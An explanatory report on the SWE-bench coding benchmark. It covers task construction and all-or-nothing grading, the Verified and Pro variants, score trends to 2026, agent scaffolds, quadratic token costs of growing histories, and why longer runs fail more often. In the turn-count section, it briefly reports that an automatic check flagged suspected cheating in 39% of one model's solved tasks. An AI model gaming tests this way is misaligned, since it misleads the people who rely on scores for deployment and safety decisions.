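# SWE-bench: how AI agents repair real software over many turns, and what their scores show about reliability

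## What SWE-bench asks and how it scores an answer

SWE-bench is a benchmark for language models that write code. It consists of a fixed set of automatically marked problems, each taken from the public record of an open-source software project. The model receives a report of a fault in a program, along with the program's code from that time, and has to change the code to fix the fault. A computer then runs the project's own tests on the changed code. When Jimenez, Yang and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *SWE-bench* (2023), the best model they tested repaired about 2% of the faults. The best models now repair more than 95% of those in the most widely used subset of the problems.

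### Issues, patches and tests

Programmers keep a project's code in a repository, which is a folder of files with a record of every change made to them. Each recorded change is a commit, and anyone with the repository can return the folder to its state at any earlier commit. Many open-source projects keep their repositories on the website GitHub, where the public can read the code and comment on it. A user who finds a bug or wants a new feature writes an issue, a post in ordinary prose that often includes a few lines of code to reproduce the bug. Someone who wants to fix it edits a copy of the code and sends the project a pull request, which is a proposal to include the edits. The maintainers, who run the project, read the proposal, sometimes argue about it or ask for changes, and merge it if they are satisfied. The edits take the form of a patch, a text file that lists which lines to delete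 and add, and where.

A unit test is a small program that runs one piece of a larger program and checks the result. A test for a function that adds numbers might call it with 2 and 2 and fail on any answer except 4. Contributors who fix a bug often add a test that would have exposed it. SWE-bench depends on this habit, because the pull request then contains both a working repair and a test that can check other repairs.

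### How 90,000 pull requests became 2,294 tasks

Jimenez and colleagues started with 12 popular Python projects, including the web framework Django and the plotting library matplotlib. They chose popular projects because these tend to be better maintained, with clearer rules for contributors and more thorough tests. From these projects they collected about 90,000 pull requests, each linked to the exact version of the code it was meant to change.

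The researchers first used the records to select pull requests that the maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's test files. For each remaining candidate, they installed the old version of the project, added the new tests from the pull request, and ran them. Then they applied the rest of the pull request, which contained the repair, and ran the tests again. They kept a candidate only if its code installed and ran, and at least one test failed before the repair and passed after it. About one pull request in forty passed both filters, which left 2,294.

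Each task instance consists of an issue, the code from before the repair, and a set of tests that the model does not see. The human repair, known as the gold patch, shows that a solution exists. The average issue is 195 words long, and the average codebase has 438,000 lines in some 3,000 files. The average gold patch adds or removes 33 lines in one or two files, so a large part of the work is finding where to make the change.

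One attraction of the procedure was that it needed very little human labor, so anyone could use it to create more tasks from another Python project. But this also meant that nobody had checked whether each issue contained enough information to pass its tests.

### One task, and the rule that grades it

SymPy, a Python library for algebra, has a function named `kernS` that turns text into a mathematical expression. One SWE-bench issue reports that the function crashes on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)` because it uses a variable called `kern` before giving it a value. The issue consists of a title, a few lines of code that trigger the crash, and the error message.

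A model has to find `kernS` in the repository, work out how the function can reach the faulty line with `kern` still undefined, and edit the code to prevent this. It submits the edit as a patch. The grading program applies the patch to the old code and runs the tests from the original pull request. One of them calls `kernS` on the exact text from the issue and checks that the result equals `2*x/(x-1)`. This test fails on the old code because the function crashes, but it passes with any correct repair, regardless of how the repair is implemented.

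Tests like this one, which fail before the gold patch and pass after it, are called fail-to-pass tests. The grader also runs pass-to-pass tests, which pass both before and after the gold patch, to check whether the model has broken something else. A task counts as resolved only if the patch applies cleanly and every test in both groups passes, with no partial credit. Companies report the resolve rate, which is the share of task instances resolved.

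Jimenez and colleagues count a median of 51 tests per task that check that existing behavior still works. But 60% of tasks have only one fail-to-pass test, so that test alone determines whether the fault counts as fixed.

One failure that the researchers examined closely shows how strict the rule is. The issue was that Sphinx, a program that generates documentation, formatted one heading badly when a certain setting was on. SWE-Llama, a model the researchers had trained to fix such issues, found the right function but changed it so that the program behaved as if the setting were always on. A test that switches the setting off failed, so the patch earned no credit, the same score as a patch full of nonsense.

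All-or-nothing scoring is defensible for bug repair, since a maintainer has little use for a fix that breaks another configuration. However, a resolve rate doesn't show how close the failed attempts came to passing. Some later benchmarks use different scoring. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) awards partial credit on 100 larger tasks through weighted criteria, and adds conditions that a patch must meet because no maintainer would merge it otherwise. The best model there, Claude Opus 5.5, scores 67.3%, but the same work would look much worse under an all-or-nothing rule. On 80 of the 100 tasks, none of the seven models earned full credit in all five of its attempts.

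### Agents and scaffolds

In the original experiments, the models never ran any code. A codebase of 438,000 lines was far too long for them to read, so a keyword search picked out files that seemed relevant to the issue, and the model wrote its patch in one go. Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, resolved 1.96% of the tasks this way. When the researchers let the search supply about four times as much text, the figure fell to 1.22%. When they gave the model exactly the files that the human had edited, it rose to 4.8%. Only 43% of Claude 2's patches were well enough formed to apply, so many attempts never reached the tests.

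Models now attempt SWE-bench as agents. An agent is a language model that acts repeatedly, with each action depending on the result of the last. It can search the files, open and edit them, run the program and check the output. The model produces only text, so a program called the scaffold carries out its commands and returns the output. *SWE-bench Verified*, the research institute Epoch AI's description of how it runs the benchmark, presents the scaffold as a simple loop in which the model takes one action and then receives the result. A turn is one pass through this loop, consisting of the model's response, its tool call and the returned output. A trajectory is the full record of a run, from the issue to the submitted patch, and the history is the part of that record that the scaffold sends back to the model at every turn.

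A score therefore measures a model and its scaffold together. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports an extreme case: GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a better one on the same 300 tasks. Such gaps have shrunk but not disappeared. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety ran GPT-5.4 on a later version of the benchmark. The model scored 50.5% with a plain command-line scaffold and 54.7% with Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. The gap was almost 15 points for the smallest model in that family.

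A model does not always score higher with its maker's own scaffold. Vals AI, a company that tests models independently, reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that GPT-5.5 resolves 82.6% of tasks with a minimal scaffold whose only tool is the command line, and 76.4% with Codex, OpenAI's scaffold.

### Lite, Verified and Pro

Running all 2,294 tasks is slow and expensive, so Jimenez and colleagues also released SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks chosen to be more self-contained and to focus on fixing bugs. The SWE-bench project has since added a Multimodal set for software with visual elements. The standard version became SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI and the original researchers released in August 2024 after OpenAI found in testing that some tasks looked hard or impossible to solve for reasons unrelated to skill.

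To make SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI hired 93 software developers with Python experience to review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on two questions: whether the issue gave enough information to work from, and whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. A rating of 2 or 3 meant a serious problem. Only the most severe of the three ratings counted for each question, so one reviewer's objection was enough to remove a task. Reviewers found serious problems with the issue text in 38.3% of tasks and with the tests in 61.1%. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks overall. Of the roughly 540 left, it kept as many of the long ones as it could and filled the rest of the 500 places at random.

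The SymPy task is among the 500 and has the best possible label on both questions. It is also fairly typical in size. The reviewers estimated that 196 of the 500 tasks would take a developer less than 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour. They assumed a developer who could find the solution, and OpenAI expected that a typical engineer would not solve all 500.

GPT-4o scored 16% on the full set and 33.2% on Verified. Part of the rise could have come from easier tasks, because Verified has a smaller share of long ones. To check this, OpenAI averaged scores over several scaffolds and compared tasks of the same estimated difficulty. Scores had also risen within these difficulty groups, most clearly in the two easiest. This would be expected if the reviewers had removed impossible tasks at every level of difficulty, rather than just hard ones.

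By 2025 the complaint had become that the tasks were too small. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) point out in *SWE-Bench Pro* that 161 of the 500 Verified tasks require changes to only one or two lines. In one Django task, about usernames that end in a stray line break, the gold patch replaces one symbol in each of two lines. The team, at the data company Scale AI, left all trivial edits out of its own benchmark. The new reference solutions average 107 lines across 4.1 files, compared with 33 lines and 1.7 files in the original SWE-bench, and the paper says the tasks may take a professional hours or days.

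SWE-bench Pro has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, divided into three sets. Anyone can download the public set of 731 tasks, which CAIS lists as covering Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. Scale AI keeps a second set of 858 similar tasks private so that it can later check whether models have become suspiciously good at the public ones. The remaining 276 tasks come from the private code of 18 startups, which sold Scale AI access. The first two sets use only open-source projects under licenses such as the GPL, which place conditions on reuse, because Deng and colleagues expected AI companies to keep such code out of their training data.

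The team also rewrote the problems. Each task has an issue-style problem statement, a list of requirements that people wrote with reference to the tests, and, where relevant, the names of the functions and classes that the tests will call. Engineers built each task's environment by hand, and the team ran the tests on the gold patch several times to remove any that passed or failed by chance.

In the first results, models scored much lower on the private code than on the public code. GPT-5 resolved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the startups' tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4 resolved 42.7% and 9.1%. Deng and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of commercial codebases. The models' familiarity with the public projects from training may also explain some of it.

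### Work that never reaches the grader

SWE-bench leaves out much of what software engineers spend their time on. One issue in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, shows several examples. A user reported that a function accepted a setting called `copy` but ignored it, and asked whether they had missed something. The maintainers could have made the setting work, explained why it did nothing, or removed it. They decided to phase it out with a warning, and settled the wording in a discussion attached to the pull request. An agent sees the user's post but not the discussion, and it has nobody to ask. Yet the test passes only if the code issues that warning in the maintainers' exact words, and OpenAI cites it as an example of an unfair test.

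Verified leaves out such cases, and Pro adds the missing decisions to the requirements. Both approaches make the grading fairer, but they also remove the work of finding out what people want. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their scores reflect how well a model carries out a change after receiving detailed instructions, and they note that the same tasks without the requirements might be interesting in their own right.

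Nobody reviews the patches, either. Jimenez and colleagues read a small sample of model patches and found that they solved the stated problem but did little else, made little use of the project's existing code, and did little to match its style. The human patches were on average more than twice as long, and many improved the code's structure in ways that would prevent later problems. The models of 2023 were weak, so these observations may not hold for current ones. Whatever the model, a clumsy patch gets the same score as a careful one if both pass the tests, and Jimenez and colleagues warn that passing tests cannot establish that code is reliable.

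SWE-bench also doesn't test maintenance, because each task starts from a fresh copy of the code and ends when the agent's fix is scored. Even an agent that takes many turns never has to build on its work from earlier tasks or deal with problems caused by a shortcut it took the week before. This is probably the most serious gap for judging how reliably agents work over long periods.

### Scores from 2023 to 2026

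The early scores are out of date, but they show how quickly agents improved. Claude 2 scored 1.96% in October 2023. SWE-agent, one of the first scaffolds made for the benchmark, reached 12.5% in April 2024. By August 2024, the best agents scored 20% on the full set and 43% on Lite. Attention then moved to Verified, where the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

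The apparent plateau did not last. R&D World (2026), which collected its figures from the developers' documents, lists 95.5% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 95.0% for Claude Fable 5 in June. Vals AI, using its minimal scaffold, also got 95.0% for Fable 5. The newest Verified results, from Vals AI on 1 September 2026, are 97.0% for Claude Opus 5, 96.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. First and third place differ by four tasks out of 500. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models.

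Models became able to solve the longer tasks last. In the same table, GPT-5, a model from 2025, resolves 84% of the tasks that should take a developer under 15 minutes, but only 26% of those that should take one to four hours. Claude Opus 5 resolves 98% and 90%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro resolves all of the longer tasks. The longer range has only 42 tasks, so each one changes the percentage by more than two points.

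Scores on Pro have followed the same course about a year later. Claude Sonnet 4.5 led the first results in September 2025 with 43.6%. *OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex advances software engineering with better reasoning and context understanding* (SiliconANGLE, 2025) reports that GPT-5.2-Codex reached 56.4% that December. In the newest figures, from June 2026, R&D World lists Mythos 5 at 80.3%, Fable 5 at 80.0% and GPT-5.5 at 58.6%. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* instead lists Fable 5 at 80.3%. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are versions of one model, but Fable 5 can score slightly lower because its safeguards sometimes redirect requests to the older Opus 4.8.

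These scores are not directly comparable, because both the set of tasks and the scaffolds changed over time. The number of tasks also varies. Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 Verified tasks because the other 16 do not run reliably on its machines, and OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5. The change from 2% to 97% is far too large for these differences to explain, but they could explain a gap of two or three points between rival models.

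OpenAI, the most prominent backer of both versions, has since dropped them. It stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026, citing faulty tests and signs that models had seen the answers in training. It withdrew its support for Pro five months later, as The Decoder reports in *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Developers have been turning to other tests. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), which launched a coding model in September, has a four-row benchmark table that does not include SWE-bench. For Gemini 4 Hydrogen, Google DeepMind lists two tests under agentic coding, Terminal-Bench 4.1 and SWE-sweep. The model scores 13.5% on SWE-sweep.

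### Why OpenAI used the score in safety decisions

AI companies promote new models with coding scores, and customers use the scores to choose tools. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) argues that customers trust these scores too much. OpenAI also used SWE-bench to assess risk under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities the company watches for and the risk levels it assigns to them. In 2024, one category was model autonomy, a model's ability to act on its own. OpenAI called unaided software engineering a key component of the "Medium" level in that category, and SWE-bench was one of several tests it used to tell whether a model had reached that level.

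OpenAI paid 93 developers to help repair SWE-bench because impossible tasks hold scores down, which can let a model cross a risk level without anyone noticing. GPT-4o's score on the full set was about half its later score on Verified. A better scaffold can also raise the score of a model already in use, so the result of a single test before release may go out of date. OpenAI wrote that its framework called for evaluations before, during and after training for this reason. It also conceded that SWE-bench covers only a narrow part of autonomy.

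The scores still had this role in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026), the audit behind the company's break with Pro, ties accurate measurement to decisions on deployment and safety under the same framework. It warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, which are a developer's arguments that a model is safe enough to release. By then scores could be too high as well as too low, since a model might have memorized the answers.

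## How an agent works through a task and how its history grows

A language model keeps no memory between responses. When an agent spends 40 turns on a task instance, the scaffold calls the model 40 times, and each call must include the instructions, the issue and a record of what the agent has done so far. The record lets the agent build on its earlier work, but because every call resends the earlier parts, the cost of a long run grows much faster than its number of turns.

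### The loop

*SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which describes the training of an open-source agent for SWE-bench, defines the loop formally. At turn k, the model receives the history hₖ and produces an action aₖ, made up of a thought (reasoning in words) and a tool call (a command in a fixed format). The scaffold runs the command and gets back an observation oₖ, such as the contents of a file, a test result or an error message. It adds aₖ and oₖ to the history, and the next turn begins. The loop ends when the agent calls the submit tool or reaches a maximum number of turns. The trajectory is the full sequence ⟨I, a₀, o₀, a₁, o₁, …, a_K⟩, where I is the issue.

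The formal version also has a state, sₖ, which includes the current contents of the files. When an agent edits a file, the state changes, but the history still contains the file as it looked when the agent last opened it. After three edits to a function, the history may contain four versions of it, only one of which matches the current file.

In the SymPy task where the function `kernS` crashes, the agent might begin by searching for the function's name. The result gives a file and a line number, and on the second turn the agent prints that part of the file. Next it might write a short script that passes the text from the issue to `kernS`, and run it to reproduce the crash. It then edits the function, reruns the script, runs some of SymPy's existing tests, deletes the script and submits. The scaffold produces the patch by comparing the edited code with the original.

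The agent doesn't have to follow this order, since the model chooses each action after receiving the last result, but the kinds of action are fairly constant. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) examined 120 runs by three older agents, 80 of them on SWE-bench Lite, with a total of 2,822 turns. More than 90% of the actions fell into eight kinds: exploring files, locating the faulty code, searching, reproducing the bug, writing a fix, running tests, tidying code and explaining.

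Every scaffold needs some limit, because an agent that never submits would otherwise run forever. Two of the agents that Bouzenia and Pradel studied had turn limits, of 40 and 100. Others limit money or tokens, the units in which models read and write (usually a short word or part of a longer one). Epoch AI allows 2 million tokens per task, not counting text that the provider has stored from earlier turns. An agent that reaches its limit can still succeed, since it may already have made a correct edit. SWE-agent, for example, had a limit of $4 per task and automatically submitted whatever edits existed when it reached that limit.

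### From a single response to a plain command line

In the first attempts at SWE-bench, the model wrote its patch in a single response. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo resolved 1.31% of the full benchmark this way, and Claude 3 Opus 3.79%. With the SWE-agent scaffold, the same models resolved 12.47% and 10.46%.

On the 300 Lite tasks, GPT-4 Turbo resolved 2.67% in a single response, 11% in a loop with an ordinary Linux command line, and 18% in a loop with SWE-agent's special tools. So slightly more than half of the improvement came from being able to act and read the results, and the rest came from the tools.

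Yang and colleagues built those tools because the models of 2024 used the command line badly. They went through folders one at a time, ran searches that returned pages of irrelevant lines, and struggled to change several lines at once. SWE-agent's search tool returned results only if there were 50 or fewer; otherwise, the agent had to narrow its query. Its file viewer displayed 100 lines at a time. Its editor replaced a range of lines, checked the edit with a linter, a program that detects errors such as bad indentation, and immediately displayed the new version. If the linter found a serious error, the editor discarded the change and prompted the agent to try again.

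SWE-agent's score on SWE-bench Lite fell from 18% to 10.3% without its special editor, and to 15% without the linter. Showing whole files instead of 100 lines at a time lowered the score to 12.7%, and showing only 30 lines lowered it to 14.3%. SWE-agent also kept its history short by replacing each tool output older than the last five with a single line.

Mini-SWE-agent, a later scaffold from the same team, drops almost all of this. Its only tool is bash, the standard Linux command line, and its core is about 100 lines of Python. Each command runs independently, so moving to another folder on one turn has no effect on the next, although edits to files remain. The scaffold adds each response and output to the end of the history and never removes anything, so the trajectory is the same as the text sent to the model. Mistakes also stay in the history. Gulati (2025) explains in *Notes on mini-swe-agent*,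 a walkthrough of the code, that when the model formats a command wrongly or a command takes too long, the scaffold adds an error message and continues.

According to the project's description, SWE-bench's *mini-swe-agent*, the change happened because models became capable enough that they no longer needed most of the special tools. The scores support this. GPT-4 Turbo solved 11% of Lite with a bare command line in 2024, while Vals AI recorded 97% on Verified for Claude Opus 5 with mini-SWE-agent. Verified is a different set of tasks, but that can't account for a gap this large.

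A minimal scaffold also makes it easier to compare models, so SWE-bench runs a bash-only leaderboard on which every model gets the same simple loop. However, the scaffold differs slightly between versions of mini-SWE-agent. Version 1 extracted commands from the model's text, while version 2 uses the tool-calling format now built into models. The SWE-bench team warns that results from the two versions are not necessarily comparable.

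### Why input grows faster than the number of turns

Suppose that the first prompt, with the instructions and the issue, has s tokens, and that each turn adds c tokens to the history, counting both the model's response and the tool's output. The model then receives s tokens on the first turn, s + c on the second, s + 2c on the third, and s + (n − 1)c on turn n. Over the whole run, the input adds up to

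n·s + c·n(n − 1)/2.

The first term grows in proportion to the number of turns, but the second grows with the square of that number. With a first prompt of 5,000 tokens and 1,000 new tokens per turn, the totals are as follows.

| Turns | Input on the last turn | Total input over the run |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24,000 | 290,000 |
| 40 | 44,000 | 980,000 |
| 80 | 84,000 | 3,560,000 |

Doubling the run from 40 to 80 turns multiplies the total by 3.6. By the last turn of the longest run, the history is about as long as a short novel, and the model has received the equivalent of 42 copies of it over the run. In this example, a limit of 2 million input tokens would allow 58 complete turns, and doubling the limit to 4 million would add only 27 more.

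The total number of tokens the model receives also depends on when text enters the history. If the agent prints a 10,000-token file on turn 5 of an 80-turn run, the model receives it on each of the 75 turns that follow, which adds 750,000 tokens. The same file printed on turn 75 adds 50,000.

Real runs add different amounts on different turns, but the pattern holds. *FlowPlan* (Sepidband, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, fixed a SWE-bench Pro issue in Ansible, a tool for managing computers. The agent found the right file on its second model call, made its first edit on the 29th, and spent the last 21 calls testing and checking. The run took 50 calls and 2.7 million tokens. The formula with the example values gives about 1.5 million tokens for 50 turns, so Claude Code probably started with a longer prompt, added more per turn, or both.

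Checking a fix uses many tokens partly because it happens late, when the history is long. Those last 21 calls were 42% of the run, but in the example they would account for 63% of the input. Sepidband and colleagues found a similar share in a broader measurement, where about two-thirds of Claude Haiku 4.5's tokens on SWE-bench Pro came after the first substantial edit.

### What prompt caching changes

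Model providers charge less for repeated text through prompt caching. When a model processes a prompt, the provider can store the intermediate results. If the next prompt starts with exactly the same text, the provider reuses those results and charges a lower rate for that part, often about a tenth of the normal price. A linear history is ideal for this because each prompt is the previous one with new text added at the end.

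In the 80-turn example, only 84,000 of the 3.56 million input tokens are new. If caching cuts the price of the rest to a tenth of the normal rate, the whole input costs as much as 432,000 tokens at the full rate, a saving of 88%. Even with caching, going from 40 to 80 turns roughly triples the input bill.

Kumar and Pandey (2026), in *TurnCost*, used 600 published trajectories of coding agents to estimate how much caching saves. They reconstructed what the model would have received on each turn and simulated the cache, because the trajectories came without billing records. The simulated cache could have supplied 98.6% of the input tokens, and charging all input at the full rate would have overstated the cost about sevenfold. These figures are close to the best case, since stored text expires after a while and switching to another model means starting with an empty cache. If the cache worked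 only 75% as well, the overstatement would be 2.4-fold.

Even with caching, every new token the model writes depends on the whole history, including outdated versions of files and abandoned ideas. Cached or not, the history must also fit into the context window, the largest amount of text a model can handle at once. GPT-4 Turbo's window held 128,000 tokens, which the example run would fill after about 120 turns.

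### How many tokens the runs use

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest measurement on SWE-bench. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, each attempted all 500 Verified tasks four times, for a total of 16,000 runs. All runs used the OpenHands scaffold, which carried the full history forward unchanged.

On average, a task took 3,500 times as many tokens as a problem about code answered in a single response, and 1,200 times as many as a chat about code over several messages. Bai and colleagues give these figures in the body of their paper, but the abstract gives 1,000 for both. Most of the extra tokens in both comparisons are input. Bai and colleagues attribute this to "exponential growth", but if the history gains a steady amount per turn, total input grows quadratically, which is much slower.

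Models differ considerably in how many tokens they use. On average, Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. The gap remained on the 230 tasks that all eight models solved, so it reflects how the models work more than which tasks they can solve. Using more tokens did not reliably lead to more success.

Token use varies even more between tasks, with a difference of about 7 million tokens between the tasks that used the most and the fewest. The human estimates of difficulty in Verified only weakly predict how many tokens a task uses. About 7% of the tasks estimated to take a developer less than 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task estimated at over an hour. Of the tasks in the longer group, 11% used fewer tokens than the average task in the shorter group.

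The agents were also poor at predicting their own token use. Bai and colleagues let each one inspect the code before estimating how many tokens a fix would take. The correlation between estimated and actual use never exceeded 0.39, and every model underestimated its use, especially of input tokens. This makes it hard to set a sensible spending limit for a task in advance.

Newer models still process long inputs. Sepidband and colleagues found that Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 used an average of 3.7 million tokens per SWE-bench Pro issue. Cached text made up 98% of this, and the model itself wrote fewer than 17,000 tokens. The more capable Claude Sonnet 5 used 1.15 million on the same tasks. In Vals AI's tests with mini-SWE-agent, Claude Opus 5 averaged 1.09 million tokens and cost $1.29 per SWE-bench Verified task, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 512,000 tokens and cost $1.15, and Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged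 5.92 million tokens and cost $2.19. Vals AI doesn't define its token count, but totals this large almost certainly include the repeated history.

### What fills the history

To see how the agent uses tokens, Bai and colleagues divided Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs into five phases. Setup (planning and first trying to reproduce the bug) took 10% of turns, exploring the code 30%, fixing it 34%, testing the fix 17%, and cleaning up and summarizing 10%. Rereading the cached history was the largest cost in every phase, even though the provider charges dozens of times as much for a token the model writes as for one it rereads from the cache.

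They also followed one run turn by turn, on a task from the astronomy library Astropy. The agent planned on turn 1, read a test file and wrote a script to reproduce the bug on turn 10, wrote another test script on turn 17, ran tests on turns 23 and 28, and finished on turn 31 with a summary. The cost of rereading the history rose slowly and steadily, with sudden peaks in cost on top whenever the agent opened a file, ran tests or wrote a long passage. Each of these actions added text to the history, which made all later turns slightly more expensive.

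Agents often return to the same files. On the tasks that every model solved, about half of the file views and edits by Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-Coder were repeat actions on the same file. The GPT-5 models did this less. In a linear history, each repeated view adds another copy of the viewed text, and the old copy stays.

Kumar and Pandey found little sign that long logs, such as the thousands of lines a program can print while it is being built, cause bloated histories, though developers often blame them. They studied 600 trajectories from two open-weight models, each running in both OpenHands and SWE-agent, on tasks that resemble SWE-bench but cover nine programming languages. The median tool output was between 118 and 286 tokens, depending on the model and scaffold, and nine in ten were shorter than about 1,300 tokens. Some outputs exceeded 10,000 tokens, but only around the top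 1% were on that scale.

Edits made up 30% of turns but produced 52% of all tool output, because the editing tools display the surrounding code after each change. Reading files and running commands, including tests, made up 67% of turns and 44% of the output. This text is hard to cut because it is often the code the agent is working on.

Kumar and Pandey attribute the short outputs to the tools, which return a section of a file or a list of matches instead of everything. The scaffolds rarely cut outputs, and signs of truncation appeared in fewer than 1% of cases. These findings may not apply to mini-SWE-agent, whose agents can print a whole file with one short command. When a scaffold cut an output and included advice on narrowing the request, the agent immediately made a narrower request 77% of the time, compared with 44% when the scaffold only marked the cut.

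Failed actions also lengthen the history. In Yang and colleagues' runs with GPT-4 Turbo, 51.7% of trajectories included at least one edit that the linter rejected. Each rejection returned an error message and the code before and after the attempted change. An agent that was about to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually getting an edit accepted, but after a single failure the chance fell to 57.2%. Current models make fewer such mistakes, but each one still stays in a linear history.

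In Kumar and Pandey's data, tool output was 66% to 74% of what each turn added to the history, and the rest was the model's own commands, code and visible thoughts. Some models also reason at length before they respond, and scaffolds treat this text differently. Kumar and Pandey assume that such reasoning uses tokens only once, when the model generates it, and that the scaffold then drops it. An agent whose reasoning is dropped can still read what it did on turn 10, but it may have lost most of its reasons for doing it.

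### Turn count and cost

Their averages imply that each turn added about 600 to 700 tokens, less than the 1,000 in the example. But the runs were long, with medians of 60 to 134 turns depending on the model and scaffold. Kumar and Pandey therefore asked whether runs were expensive because they had more turns or because their tools returned more text.

The number of turns alone explained 84% of the variation in the logarithm of cost, and the average size of tool outputs explained 4%. The shortest tenth of runs had a median of 36 turns, and the longest tenth had a median of 168. The longest tenth cost seven times as much as the shortest, although their typical tool output was half as large.

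As Kumar and Pandey acknowledge, part of this result follows from how cost is calculated. The cost of a run is the sum of the costs of its turns, so more turns nearly always mean a higher cost. But the formula alone doesn't guarantee that output size would matter so little. Cost also rose faster than the number of turns, increasing by a factor of about 2.3 each time the turns doubled. That is less than the near-quadrupling of total input in the example, probably because caching makes the repeated text cheap and because the longer runs had smaller outputs.

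The trajectories were collected for training models, and they also leave out some of the longest runs, since every run that reached its turn limit was excluded. An agent that prints the same huge log until it runs out of turns would not appear, so large outputs may be more common than these figures suggest.

Most methods for reducing the cost of agents shorten tool output or send some work to a cheaper model. Kumar and Pandey argue that removing unnecessary turns could save more, since each turn adds text that the model receives on every later turn. They did not test whether agents can still fix the bug without those turns.

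## How success varies with the number of turns

Almost every coding agent that researchers have examined fails more often in long runs than in short ones. Researchers don't set the number of turns in these studies. It depends on how hard the task is and how well the run is going. Long runs may therefore fail more often because the task was hard or the agent was already struggling, rather than because agents become less reliable the longer they work.

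### Failed runs are longer

The pattern was already visible in 2024, when Yang and colleagues ran SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo on the full benchmark. Solved tasks took a mean of 14.7 turns and a median of 12, while failed ones averaged 21. These figures exclude runs that used up the $4 allowed per task. About 93% of solved runs ended before reaching that limit, compared with 69% of all runs. Since the overall resolve rate was 12.47%, about 17% of the runs that ended before the limit succeeded, compared with only about 3% of those that reached it.

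In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025) compared solved and failed runs by three agents. They counted each thought, action and result as a separate step, so one turn can be up to three steps. These are the agents' averages on SWE-bench Verified.

| Agent | Steps in solved runs | Steps in failed runs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 152 | 180 | +18.5% |
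| Prometheus | 147 | 221 | +50.7% |
| OpenHands | 54 | 99 | +82.5% |

Each agent used a different model, so the table doesn't show which scaffold is best at avoiding long failures. On SWE-bench Lite, the gaps ranged from 12.6% to 56.6%. Failed runs also varied more in length than solved ones. Prometheus's failed runs on Verified took between 11 and 715 steps.

Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) found the same pattern in a larger study, *Beyond Resolution Rates*, which analyzed 9,374 runs by 19 agents on Verified. They counted each action with its result as one step, which is close to a turn. Every agent's failed runs were longer on average than its solved runs, by 14% to 112%. The difference was 30.5% for the strongest agent, which used Claude Opus 4.5 and solved 79.2% of the tasks, so the pattern isn't limited to weak models.

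Song and colleagues looked at the resolve rate for each number of turns instead of comparing averages. To collect training data, they had two open-weight models attempt tasks from four datasets that resemble SWE-bench and together contain more than 27,000 tasks. The resolve rate fell as the number of turns rose in all four. Most of the solved runs took between 20 and 60 turns, and only about 5% went past 100 turns or 80,000 tokens.

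The pattern also appears in larger jobs. In *ProjDevBench* (2026), where agents build whole software projects, problems that took more turns tended to score lower. The rank correlation between turns and score was −0.67, where −1 would mean that a problem with more turns always scored lower.

### Turn counts of newer models

The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *AgentCompass* (2026) gives average turn counts for seven newer models. The averages for SWE-bench Pro appear below, with each model's score in two scaffolds.

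| Model | Mean turns | Score with mini-SWE-agent | Score with OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30 | 66.2% | 73.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44 | 50.0% | 41.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 47 | 52.9% | 56.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 58 | 58.1% | 61.3% |
| Qwen3.5 | 59 | 43.6% | 42.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 68 | 78.8% | 77.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76 | 39.3% | 45.7% |

The number of turns a model takes is a poor predictor of its score. Claude Opus 4.8 takes the fewest and scores well, but GLM-5.2 takes more than twice as many and scores higher. Part of GLM-5.2's lead may not be genuine, because an automatic check flagged suspected cheating in 39% of the tasks the model solved with mini-SWE-agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro takes the most turns and has the lowest score with mini-SWE-agent.

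These averages combine solved and failed runs, so they can't show whether newer models still take longer when they fail. They do show that the usual number of turns varies widely between models. On a set of tasks in several programming languages, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 100 turns and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 19. A 60-turn run would be unusually short for Gemini but unusually long for Claude, so studies that pool runs from several models can easily mistake one model's normal run for a long one.

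### Hard tasks take more turns

There are three main explanations for why long runs fail more often. Hard tasks may need more turns, and agents fail more often on hard tasks. Agents may get stuck and keep going instead of stopping. Or the long history itself may cause the model to make worse decisions at turn 80 than it would about the same problem with a shorter history.

If longer runs fail more often because their tasks are harder, shortening the runs will not make agents more successful. If agents fail because they get stuck, stopping them earlier would save money, and a fresh start might help. Giving an agent less text to read would by itself improve its results only if the text from earlier turns does harm.

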